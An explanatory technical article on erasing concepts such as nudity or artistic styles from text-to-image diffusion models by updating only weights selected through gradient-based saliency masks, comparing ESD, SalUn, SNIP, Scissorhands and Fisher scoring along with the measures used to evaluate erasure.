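# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by updating only selected weights

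## Erasing a concept from an image generator, and the case for changing only some weights

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a given object, artistic style, person or kind of content but still produces everything else. The generator is a neural network, and what it can draw depends on its weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. Since 2023, several research groups have tried erasing concepts by changing only some of these weights. They score every weight by how much it matters to the unwanted concept, change the highest-scoring ones, and leave the rest unchanged.

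Image generators trained on huge collections of web images can produce pornography and imitate living artists when prompted with their names. Filtering the output does little to prevent this when anyone can download the model. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, came with a filter for explicit images, but users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public, as *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out. If a concept is instead erased by changing the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets the changed version.

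### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that this literature still uses. Take a training image $x_0$, draw random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is a step number, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. At low $t$ the picture is nearly intact; at the last step (number 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' setup) practically nothing but noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and in a text-to-image model also the prompt $c$, and it has to predict the noise that went in. Training lowers the mean squared error of that prediction:

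$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's prediction. Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes a scaled part of the noise that the network predicts, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats until an image is left.

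This loss doesn't refer to objects or styles. The network learns to represent airplanes only because doing so helps it predict the noise in airplane pictures. Training doesn't reserve particular weights for airplanes.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, which made it much cheaper, and added a general way to steer it with text. Stable Diffusion follows their design and has three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A U-Net, a network that handles the image at several resolutions, predicts the noise. A decoder expands the finished compressed image into pixels. Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute

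$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from locations in the image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded prompt. Where a location's query matches a word's key, more of that word's value flows into that location. (The number $d$ only keeps the scale under control.)

Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which image locations attend to one another, contributed to the car's features whether or not the word was there. So even in this small example, at least two kinds of layer help draw the car.

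One more detail of generation will come up again. At each step the model usually predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha > 1$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right]$$

This is classifier-free guidance, and it pushes the image towards the prompt.

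### Retraining as the ideal

The terms used in concept erasure come from machine unlearning, a field that began with removing private records from trained models. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it must keep. In the textbook case, the retain set is the rest of the training data. The ideal result is the model produced by retraining from scratch on the retain set alone, since the forget set would have had no influence on it.

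Retraining on filtered data is hardly an option for a large generator. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to Gandikota and colleagues. Even so, on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to draw out inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

A concept also has no clear-cut forget set. Nobody can list the training images from which a model learned about nudity or a painter's style, so researchers create a substitute. For *SalUn*, one of the first methods to use a mask, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and used those as the forget set. The retain set was another 800 images, of people wearing clothes, which very narrowly represent everything else the model can draw.

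Erasure can be compared with retraining when the model is small. Fan and colleagues retrained a diffusion model for 80,000 iterations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, with one class left out. They skipped the comparison for Stable Diffusion because retraining it would be too expensive.

### Too much forgetting, or too little

The same CIFAR-10 model shows why methods that need less compute than retraining fall short. Fan and colleagues tried to make it forget "airplane" with several standard methods and compared the resulting images with those from the retrained model. The retrained model produced unrelated images when given the label "airplane" and generated cars, birds, horses and trucks as well as before.

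Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Random labeling trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set, which for a generator means pairing "airplane" with pictures of something else. Both methods over-forgot, removing the airplanes but also lowering the quality of the other classes. This is probably because neither method, in its plain form, uses the retain set, and the weights it changes are also used to generate the other classes. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because squared error has no upper limit.

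Plain fine-tuning continues training on the retain set only, and relies on networks tending to forget what they are no longer trained on. It erased too little, and the model kept generating airplanes. A trained model already fits the retain set well, so further training on it presumably changes the weights little.

This demonstration is a grid of sample pictures made with one setting of each method, so it doesn't establish a general rule. In the same paper's experiments on an image classifier, gradient ascent and fine-tuning behaved as expected. After gradient ascent was used to forget one class, the classifier got 99.91% of the forget set wrong but only 38.92% of the retained training images right. After fine-tuning, it got only 31.69% of the forget set wrong. But random labeling did quite well on the classifier, which suggests that classifier results are a poor guide to generators. The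 classifier got 89.33% of the forget set wrong and 99.92% of the retained images right, with none of the collateral damage that appeared in the diffusion model.

Methods designed for generators have the same trade-off. The usual unmasked baseline is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues. It fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept matches $u - \eta\,(p - u)$, where $p$ and $u$ are the frozen original's noise predictions with and without the concept as prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is guidance with the sign reversed. Training takes 1,000 steps and needs only the concept's name, with no outside images. In the object-erasure tests of *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), ESD preserved other objects well but still generated some of the erased ones, including churches. UCE (Unified Concept Editing),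 which computes new cross-attention weights directly from a formula, had the highest erasure and the worst preservation in that comparison.

### The hypothesis behind masks

If over-forgetting is damage to weights that other content needs, an obvious remedy is to leave those weights unchanged. If a concept depends mainly on a subset of the weights, updating only that subset should protect other content, even if the updates are crude. A mask freezes the remaining weights. It is a list with a one or a zero for each weight, indicating whether that weight may change. The share of weights that may change is called the update fraction.

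Fan and colleagues justify updating only some weights by citing evidence that large networks are modular "to some extent", meaning that they break down into parts that can be updated separately. This is a modest premise for a fairly strong conclusion, which depends on three separate claims. A method may satisfy one of them and fail on the rest.

To find the relevant weights, a method needs a score that takes little compute and ranks weights roughly by their real importance. The common scores use gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change to a weight, but erasure often makes larger changes.

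The weights also have to be specific to the concept. A weight with a large effect on airplanes may affect birds, or edges and skies in general, just as much. A score computed only on the forget set contains no information about birds, so it can't be used to distinguish such a weight from one that is specific to airplanes.

Changing only the selected weights must also be enough to erase the concept. The frozen weights may retain enough of it that the model can still generate it from an unusual prompt or relearn it with a little further training.

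ESD gives some early evidence on this at the level of whole groups of layers. It also restricts which weights change, though a person chose the layers by hand rather than using a score. One variant, ESD-x, tunes only the cross-attention layers, and another, ESD-u, tunes only the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues erased the style of Van Gogh, ESD-x removed it when the prompt named him and hardly affected other artists' styles. ESD-u removed aspects of the style from many other painters' work as well. For nudity they preferred ESD-u because its effect is global, and explicit images often appear in response to prompts that never mention nudity. The more specific choice of weights was therefore less sufficient for erasure. A mask over individual weights is finer and might avoid this trade-off, but this needs to be tested, above all by comparing a scored mask with a random one of the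 same size.

### From a sparse model to a sparse update

Masks of this kind had a precursor in work on pruning, which sets a network's less useful weights to zero. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, found that pruned classifiers forget more easily. In their theoretical analysis of using gradient ascent to remove a single data point, the upper bound on the distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained model shrinks as pruning removes more weights. In their experiments, fine-tuning a full CIFAR-10 classifier to forget one class made it misclassify 22.53% of the forget set, compared with 73.64% when 95% of the weights had been pruned beforehand and 100% for a retrained model.

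They also merged the two stages by adding an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the fine-tuning loss on the retain set:

$$\theta_u = \arg\min_\theta\; L_u(\theta;\theta_o,\mathcal{D}_r) + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The original weights are $\theta_o$, the retain set is $\mathcal{D}_r$, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, but training on the retain set counteracts this for the weights that performance on that set depends on, so weights that served only the forget set tend to shrink. The penalty's strength has to be chosen carefully. In a test that removed a random tenth of the training data, test accuracy was 87.30% with a constant $\gamma$ and 91.26% with a $\gamma$ that declined over the run, compared with 94.42% for retraining. Both versions took about two and a half minutes, while retraining took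 42.

Fan and colleagues kept the idea of concentrating on part of the network, but they made the update sparse and left the model dense, so it differs from the original only where the mask allows. Their first reason is that finding a good sparse pattern for something like a diffusion model is hard. Their second is that many users would not want a sparse model because it performs worse. They cite their airplane demonstration for the second reason, which is an odd choice because the L1 method failed there by forgetting too little. The classifier results support them better, since even retraining lost about three points of test accuracy in Jia and colleagues' experiments when 95% of the weights were removed.

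The two approaches also differ in where the mask comes from. Jia and colleagues wanted a pruning method that depends as little as possible on the forget set, and found that iterative pruning, which depends heavily on the full training data, did not help forgetting at all. A SalUn-style saliency mask is computed directly from the forget set. The success of pruning is therefore only weak support for masks, especially since the L1 method forgot a whole class perfectly in Fan and colleagues' classifier but failed in their diffusion model.

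### What the usual measures miss

Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images generated for the erased concept that a classifier does not recognize as that concept. Both broken images and sensible substitutes therefore count as successes. ESD reached a UA of 100% on CIFAR-10, and Fan and colleagues suspect this was partly because its images of the forgotten class were poor. They were promoting a rival method, but ESD's images of the other classes were also measurably worse than the retrained model's. A higher UA is not always better. Jia and colleagues, who use the measure for classifiers, judge a method by how close it comes to retraining. When the forget set is a random tenth of the data, a retrained classifier misclassifies only 5.41% of it, so a model that misclassified all of it would have forgotten far too much.

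UA also depends on the prompts. Gandikota and colleagues claimed in March 2023 that nobody could circumvent their erasure, even with access to the weights. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported that classifiers rarely recognized erased objects in the output of such models, but that the concepts came back when a specially trained word embedding replaced their names in the prompt.

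Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far generated images differ statistically from a set of reference images, and lower is better. The score depends on the reference set, so FID values from different papers are rarely comparable. Ho and colleagues, for example, scored the same model at 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against test images. FID pools all images, so it can miss severe damage to one class when many others are intact, and it doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. A method can also get a good FID by barely changing the model. In Fan and colleagues' tests on ten classes of photographs, a method called Forget-Me-Not had an average FID of 1.30, better than ESD's 1.49, but a UA of only 42.54%.

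CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using a network that maps images and text into the same space. A higher score means a closer match. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), which still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its test bed, checks for damage to unrelated concepts with both CLIP scores and classification scores. But an average over unrelated prompts will not reveal harm to concepts closely related to the target, such as the other painters whose work ESD-u altered, so the test prompts have to include those concepts too.

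Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts, worded or optimized to get around the erasure, that make the model show the concept again. Lower is better. (Jia and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the success of hidden triggers planted in training data.) A low ASR against one attack is limited evidence of robustness, since a stronger search for prompts may succeed where a weaker one failed. ASR also describes only a model whose weights stay fixed, and anyone who has downloaded the model can train it further.

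## How weights are scored and a mask is made

Making a mask takes one pass over the forget set, before any erasing begins. The original model predicts the noise in each forget image, just as in training. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the prediction error, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A formula combines the gradients from all the images into one score per weight. The mask allows updates to the weights that score above a threshold and freezes the rest.

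The finished mask usually goes into a file, because erasing is a separate job. RamailoTech's *Train Config*, a page of settings for a repackaged saliency-unlearning tool for Stable Diffusion, has a separate configuration for mask generation, with a threshold of 0.5 and an output folder for the masks. The erasing program then multiplies every update by the mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

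Here $m$ is the mask, $g$ is the gradient of whatever loss the method uses for erasing, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

A zero in the mask blocks a weight's gradient, but the weight can still change. Many optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the loss, and momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. When Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested masks in image classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, they held every frozen weight at its original value and cleared its momentum at each step.

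### The absolute gradient

SalUn has the simplest score. Fan and colleagues take the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$, evaluate it at the original weights $\theta_o$, and drop the sign:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta=\theta_o}$$

If weight $i$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the loss changes by about $s_i\,|\delta|$. A small change to a high-scoring weight therefore has a large effect on the model's error on the forget images. The score ignores sign, so it is the same whether the method later raises or lowers the loss.

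SalUn uses this loss only to score the weights. It erases by random labeling, which updates them with a different loss. Fan and colleagues say that the forgetting loss of any existing method could be used for scoring, and that they chose this one because it was simple and worked. Using two different losses could matter, though, because a weight may have a large effect on how well the model renders wings and still be a poor one to change when trying to break the link between the word "airplane" and the picture.

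### Gradient times weight

Connection sensitivity estimates the effect of removing a weight altogether. The idea comes from pruning. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to find out, before training a network, which of its connections it could do without. They start from the difference between the loss with weight $j$ in place and the loss with that weight set to zero:

$$\Delta L_j = L(\theta) - L(\theta - \theta_j e_j)$$

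where $e_j$ is a vector with a one in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Computing this exactly takes a separate run through the data for every weight, which is hopeless with millions of them. A first-order expansion avoids the problem. Setting the weight to zero means changing it by $-\theta_j$, so

$$L(\theta - \theta_j e_j) \approx L(\theta) - \theta_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta L_j \approx \theta_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

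Lee and colleagues get the same product by attaching a switch to each connection, with value 1 for present and 0 for absent, and differentiating the loss with respect to the switch. One forward and one backward pass then give the estimate for all the weights.

The expansion approximates the loss curve with a straight line from $\theta_j$ to zero, which is a long distance for a large weight. It also treats each weight as if it were the only one removed. If two weights serve the same function, removing both destroys that function, even though removing either one alone may have little effect.

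SNIP's final score is the size of this product, divided by the total over all the weights:

$$s_j = \frac{\left|\theta_j\,\partial L/\partial\theta_j\right|}{\sum_k \left|\theta_k\,\partial L/\partial\theta_k\right|}$$

The division doesn't change the ranking, but taking absolute values does. Lee and colleagues take absolute values so that connections with a strong effect in either direction stay in the network, where training can use them. SNIP keeps the highest-scoring connections and prunes the rest.

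Wu and Harandi (2024), in *Scissorhands*, apply the score to a trained model and use it the other way round. They compute it on the forget set and reinitialize the weights that score highest. Their formula, however, has no absolute value:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\theta_j\,\frac{\partial \ell(\theta;x,y)}{\partial\theta_j}\right]$$

The sign matters because a positive $\Delta L_j$ means that the loss is lower without the weight. A program that followed the formula literally and took the largest signed values would start with the weights whose removal improves the model's fit to the forget set and end with the weights that the concept depends on. Wu and Harandi describe a salient weight as one that is large and significantly affects the loss, so they probably mean the size of the product, and an implementation should probably take the absolute value. Even then, SNIP's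 reason for dropping the sign doesn't carry over well, because erasure needs the weights whose removal raises the loss on the forget set, and the absolute value also selects weights whose removal lowers it.

An example with four weights shows how much the two scores can differ. The update fraction is one half, so each score selects two weights, shown in bold.

| Weight | Gradient | Value | Absolute gradient | Gradient times weight |
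|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | **0.5** | **0.45** |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | **0.2** |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Weight 1 has the steepest slope but is already close to zero, so removing it changes its value very little. Weight 3 has a shallow slope, but removing it changes its value by 2.0. SNIP's normalization divides the products by their sum, 0.731, which gives about 0.11, 0.62, 0.27 and 0.001 and leaves the order unchanged. All four products are positive, so the signed formula selects the same pair here. If weight 2 were 0.9 instead of −0.9, its product would be −0.45, and the signed formula would rank it last and select weights 3 and 1.

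The better score depends on how the selected weights are changed. Fine-tuning takes small steps from a weight's current value, so the slope is the relevant quantity. The product estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, so it suits zeroing. SalUn fine-tunes the selected weights and Scissorhands overwrites them, so each uses a reasonable score, although Scissorhands replaces the weights with random values rather than zeros.

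Multiplying by the weight also makes the score less dependent on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Suppose a normalization step rescales a layer's output to a standard size. Making all the layer's weights ten times larger then doesn't change the model's predictions, but it makes the gradients ten times smaller. Scoring by the absolute gradient alone would therefore rank the whole layer lower. The product of weight and gradient stays the same because the factors of ten cancel.

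### Squared gradients

The diagonal Fisher score squares each example's gradient before averaging over the $n$ examples in the forget set:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell(\theta;x_k)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The Fisher score is named after the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its weights. The matrix's diagonal has one entry per weight. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for teaching a network new tasks without losing old ones, also uses these entries to decide which weights to protect.

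Squaring gradients before averaging them can change how weights are ranked when gradients from different examples cancel. Suppose the forget set has two images, and one weight has a gradient of +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The average is zero, so the absolute gradient and gradient times weight are both zero, but the Fisher score is $(1+1)/2 = 1$. A second weight with a gradient of +0.1 on both images has an average of 0.1 and a Fisher score of 0.01. The absolute gradient therefore ranks the second weight higher, while the Fisher score ranks the first higher by a factor of 100.

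The first weight matters to both images, but a small increase would make the model worse on one and better on the other, so the two effects cancel in the average. Training moves weights towards values where such opposing effects balance, so a score based on the average gradient can miss weights that the model has already tuned well for the concept. In a diffusion model, each image's gradient also depends on the noise step and the noise drawn, so the average covers these too. The score could therefore also miss a weight that has opposite effects at high and low noise.

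Older pruning methods dealt with this by using curvature. Lee and colleagues list one such score, $\theta_j^2 H_{jj}/2$, where $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight $j$. This is the next term in the expansion that produced gradient times weight, and in a well-trained network it can be larger than the first-order term. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks, so researchers often use the diagonal Fisher score instead, which takes less.

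The per-example version takes extra computation because standard training software returns only one average gradient per batch. Habbati and colleagues squared the batch gradients instead, which brings back some of the cancellation. If a batch contains both images from the example, its gradient is zero, and so is the square. More generally, if the per-example gradients for a weight have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their squares average $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, but the squared gradient of a random batch of $B$ examples averages only $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. With large batches, the ranking approaches that of the absolute gradient. This may partly explain why their Fisher masks selected nearly the same weights as SalUn's. They attribute the overlap to gradients being concentrated in the network's late layers, which affects both scores.

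All three scores need a backward pass through the model, which some pruning-based methods avoid by scoring with the network's activations.

### Setting the threshold

SalUn's mask has a one wherever the score reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m_i = \mathbb{1}\left[s_i \ge \gamma\right]$$

Fan and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as the median of the gradient vector, but they must mean the median of the absolute values. In the example above, the absolute gradients have a median of 0.3, which selects weights 1 and 2 as intended. The signed gradients have a median of 0.075, which would also select weight 3. A real network has similar numbers of positive and negative gradients, so the signed median would be close to zero and the mask would select almost every weight.

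A median threshold is the same as a top-$k$ rule with $k$ set to half the weights. Either rule sets the fraction of weights to update in advance, so a mask for nudity and a mask for golf balls have the same number of ones, and mask size isn't evidence of how widely a concept is spread across the model's weights. A fixed numerical threshold would let the size vary, but gradient magnitudes differ so much between models and losses that each combination would need its own threshold.

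Fan and colleagues chose to update half of the weights based on experiments. On their CIFAR-10 diffusion model, updating 90% of the weights erased airplanes but made the images worse, while updating only 10% failed to erase them. In their classifier tests, the best fraction became smaller as the amount of data to forget grew. They attribute this to a larger forget set having a larger impact on the model, so that the update has to be limited to fewer weights. In these small experiments, they could tune the fraction by comparing the results with a retrained model. They had no retrained model for Stable Diffusion, so they kept the fraction at one half.

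Fan and colleagues also tried a soft version without a threshold. It starts with every weight free to change and adds a penalty on the total change, $\beta\lVert\theta-\theta_o\rVert_1$. After each training step, the algorithm moves every weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, and any weight that has moved less than that amount returns to its original value. Jia and colleagues' L1 penalty pulled weights towards zero, but this one pulls them towards the original model, so training determines which weights change. The soft version did somewhat worse than the fixed mask when the task was to remove a random tenth of a classifier's training data. Averaged over four measures, the fixed mask differed from retraining by 1.15 percentage points and the soft version by 2.19. Fan and colleagues suspect that the soft version is not strictly sparse enough.

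Weights can also be ranked all together or layer by layer. SNIP and SalUn rank them all together, as do Habbati and colleagues, who report that the selected weights are spread unevenly across layers. When half of all the weights in a CIFAR-10 classifier were selected, the mask included 92% of the first layer and 99% of the final classification layer, but only 48% of the last residual block, the group of layers just before the classification layer. That block still contained 71% of the selected weights because it holds about three quarters of the network's weights. In a classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the mask included only 28% of the classification layer.

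Ranking weights within each layer would select the same share of every layer for updating. This would keep differences in scale between layers from affecting the selection, but it would also force the method to change layers that may have little to do with the concept. The choice matters for Stable Diffusion because ESD affected other painters' styles much more when it tuned the layers outside cross-attention. With a global ranking, the size of the gradients determines how the selected weights are divided between cross-attention and the other layers.

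### How many examples, and how often

Scoring needs little data, at least in classifiers. Lee and colleagues used a single batch of 100 images for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 128 for CIFAR-10. Wu and Harandi report that about 3% of the forget set was enough for Scissorhands to beat the methods they compared it with on CIFAR-100. For nudity in Stable Diffusion, their forget set had about 400 generated images, half as many as Fan and colleagues used.

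When Wu and Harandi scored weights with a larger part of the forget set, accuracy fell on the retained and test data as well as on the forget set, even though more examples should help by making the average gradient less noisy. They suggest this happens particularly when the forget set resembles the retain set, as it does when the task is to forget randomly chosen training images. A better estimate of which weights matter to a random sample is also a better estimate of which weights matter to the rest of the training data. A concept such as nudity is less like the retain set, so the problem may be smaller there, but these classifier results don't show whether it is.

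SalUn and Scissorhands compute the scores once, on the original model. SalUn then keeps the same mask for the whole run, which is 1,000 iterations for the CIFAR-10 diffusion model and five passes over the data for Stable Diffusion. As the unfrozen weights change, the gradients of all the other weights change too, so the mask may keep a weight frozen because it scored low at the start, even if the model now relies on that weight to draw the concept.

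Recomputing the mask during training would fix this, but it would require extra passes over the forget set. It would also weaken the mask's intended protection, because a weight that is frozen now may have changed under an earlier mask. If each new mask made an independent random half of the weights trainable, 97% of them would have been trainable at some point after five masks. Successive saliency masks would overlap more than that, so the real figure would be lower, but the fraction of weights updated under a single mask would still understate how much of the model had changed.

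### What "sparsity" means in different papers

Papers on masks give their settings as a "sparsity" but define the word differently. Fan and colleagues use it for the share of weights that the mask freezes, while Habbati and colleagues, who tested SalUn's own mask, use it for the share that the mask allows to be updated. Lee and colleagues use "sparsity level" for the number of weights that remain after pruning when defining their method, but for the percentage removed when reporting experiments.

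Wu and Harandi's description of $k$ has the same problem. They define $k$ as the percentage of weights to reinitialize, but then explain that accuracy rises with $k$ because the method reinitializes fewer weights. Their classifier experiments used values from 0.9 to just under 1. Reinitializing at least 90% of a network would be close to training it from scratch, so in these experiments $k$ is probably the share of weights kept, with at most a tenth reinitialized.

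| Source | Term | What a setting of 90% means |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | sparsity | 10% updated, 90% frozen |
| Habbati and colleagues | sparsity | 90% updated, 10% frozen |
| Lee and colleagues, in their experiments | sparsity level | 10% kept, 90% pruned |
| Wu and Harandi, in the definition | $k$ | 90% reinitialized |
| Wu and Harandi, in their experiments | $k$ | probably 10% reinitialized |

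Fan and colleagues and Habbati and colleagues define the setting in opposite ways, one as the share of weights frozen and the other as the share updated. The two definitions give the same split at the usual setting of 50%, but Habbati and colleagues' lowest value, 0.1, corresponds to 90% in Fan and colleagues' tests.

### Why a high score does not make a weight specific

A score computed on the forget set alone can't show that a weight is specific to the concept, and for gradient scores there is a mathematical reason to expect that many high-scoring weights are not. Take the textbook case, with $n_f$ training examples in the forget set and the other $n_r$ in the retain set. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the total gradient for every weight is zero:

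$$n_f\,g_{f,i} + n_r\,g_{r,i} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |g_{f,i}| = \frac{n_r}{n_f}\,|g_{r,i}|$$

where $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the average gradients for weight $i$ on the two sets. The score on the forget set is then the score on the retain set times a constant, and the constant is the same for every weight. Both sets produce the same ranking and therefore the same mask. A mask for airplanes would be identical to a mask for everything except airplanes. The size of gradient times weight has the same property, since the weight's value is the same in both cases.

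Real networks don't reach an exact minimum, and weight decay shifts the point where they settle, so the two masks differ in practice. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Stable Diffusion when the forget set consists of newly generated images. Still, it implies that showing a mask is specific to the forget set requires evidence from outside that set. In their classifiers, Habbati and colleagues found that a class's mask overlapped with the retain set's mask about as much as with the masks of other classes.

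The identity doesn't apply to the Fisher score, because squared terms can't cancel each other. But the Fisher score can also be high for a weight that the model uses for almost everything.

One remedy is to score each weight on the retain set too and select the weights whose two scores differ most. Habbati and colleagues tried a mask based on the difference between the average gradients on the two sets, for one class and one random seed. The mask was not noticeably more specific, and the selected weights were even more concentrated in the last residual block. This is expected near a minimum, where the two gradients are almost opposite multiples of each other, so their difference ranks the weights in nearly the same order as before. Comparing Fisher scores from the two sets would avoid this problem, but the result would still depend on the retain set. If it contains only pictures of clothed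 people, as in SalUn's nudity experiment, a weight that the model needs for landscapes could still be scored as specific to nudity.

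## Fine-tuning only the masked weights: SalUn and PECKER

SalUn combines the absolute-gradient mask with random labeling, the method that removed airplanes from the CIFAR-10 diffusion model but damaged its other classes. Fan and colleagues treat the mask as an add-on to existing unlearning methods. They combined it with four such methods in an image classifier and chose random labeling because its results came closest to those of retraining.

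### Splitting the model in two

They write the erased model $\theta_u$ as the sum of an updated part and a frozen part:

$$\theta_u = \underbrace{m\odot(\theta_o+\Delta\theta)}_{\text{updated}} + \underbrace{(1-m)\odot\theta_o}_{\text{frozen}}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change learned in training for the weights that the mask $m$ selects. The other weights keep their original values.

Training starts from a copy of the original model. Each step draws a batch from the pooled forget and retain sets and updates only the masked weights, using the gradient of the erasing loss.

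The four weights in the earlier example were 0.1, −0.9, 2.0 and 0.02, and the mask selected weights 1 and 2 by absolute gradient. Suppose the erasing loss has gradients of 0.5, −1, 4 and 0.3 on the first batch, and the learning rate is 0.1. Weight 1 falls to 0.05 and weight 2 rises to −0.8. Weight 3 stays at 2.0, even though the erasing loss is most sensitive to it, because the mask was computed from a different loss and excludes it.

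The mask limits which weights change, but not by how much. A high learning rate and a long run could still change the selected half enough to ruin every picture, so SalUn also depends on short training and on a loss term that preserves the model's performance on the retain set.

### Matching one prompt to another

For image generators, the erasing loss has two terms:

$$L(\theta_u)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,c',t)-\epsilon_{\theta_u}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\right]+\beta\,L_{\text{train}}(\theta_u;\mathcal{D}_r)$$

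The first term is the squared difference between two noise predictions for $x_t$, an image from the forget set with noise added. The network makes one prediction with the prompt for the erased concept, $c$, and the other with a prompt for a different concept, $c'$. If this term reaches zero, the model makes the same predictions for both prompts, at least on noisy versions of the forget images. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, weighted by $\beta$.

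ESD pushes the prediction away from the unwanted concept and leaves open what should appear instead. SalUn names the replacement.

Fan and colleagues' prose describes a different procedure. They write that SalUn associates the erased concept's prompt with a "misaligned image", meaning an image that doesn't show the concept, but no such image appears in the formula's first term. Their pseudocode, on the other hand, keeps the forget images and relabels them with another concept, and Fan and colleagues describe it the same way in their conference slides. Taken literally, the three descriptions would train the model on different things:

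| Description | Noisy image shows | Prompt names | Prediction should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched image | another concept | erased concept | the noise that was added |
| Relabeled image | erased concept | another concept | the noise that was added |
| Formula | erased concept | erased concept | the model's prediction for another concept |

Ordinary training on the relabeled images would backfire. Wrong labels make a classifier worse at recognizing the forget set because they change the output it learns to give, but a generator takes the label as its input prompt. Training it on nude pictures captioned "a person wearing clothes" would therefore teach it to draw nudes when someone asks for a clothed person. The pseudocode avoids this by taking its gradients from the formula's loss and using the new label only to supply $c'$.

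The formula also doesn't specify whether the prediction for $c'$ is treated as a fixed target. Both predictions come from the weights being trained, so training can close the gap between them by moving "nude person" towards "clothed person" or, unless the target is fixed, the reverse. Anyone reimplementing SalUn needs to check this in the code released on GitHub by OPTML Group, the research group behind the paper. In the nudity experiment, the retain term gives some protection either way, since it trains the model to draw clothed people for the prompt used as $c'$.

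How much the first term teaches depends on the noise level. By the mixing formula for $x_t$, if two prompts imply clean pictures that differ by $\Delta x$, the noise predictions differ in size by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\lVert\Delta x\rVert$$

When there is little noise, the image is already visible and the prompt hardly affects the prediction, so $\Delta x$ is tiny. When the image is almost all noise, $\Delta x$ can be large, but the factor in front of it is close to zero. So most of the training signal probably comes from intermediate noise levels.

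The first term of the loss pairs the erased prompt only with noisy pictures of nude people. But once the model starts to produce a clothed person for that prompt, the remaining steps work on a half-finished picture of a clothed person. The model's behavior in those steps depends on how well the training generalizes.

### Settings for nudity

In the nudity experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, $c$ is "a photo of a nude person" and $c'$ is "a photo of a person wearing clothes", so the labels are not random. Fan and colleagues used the same two prompts to generate the 800 forget images and 800 retain images. They used the nude prompt to compute the mask, which let half of the weights change. Training ran for five epochs (passes over the data) with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 8 and $\beta=0.5$.

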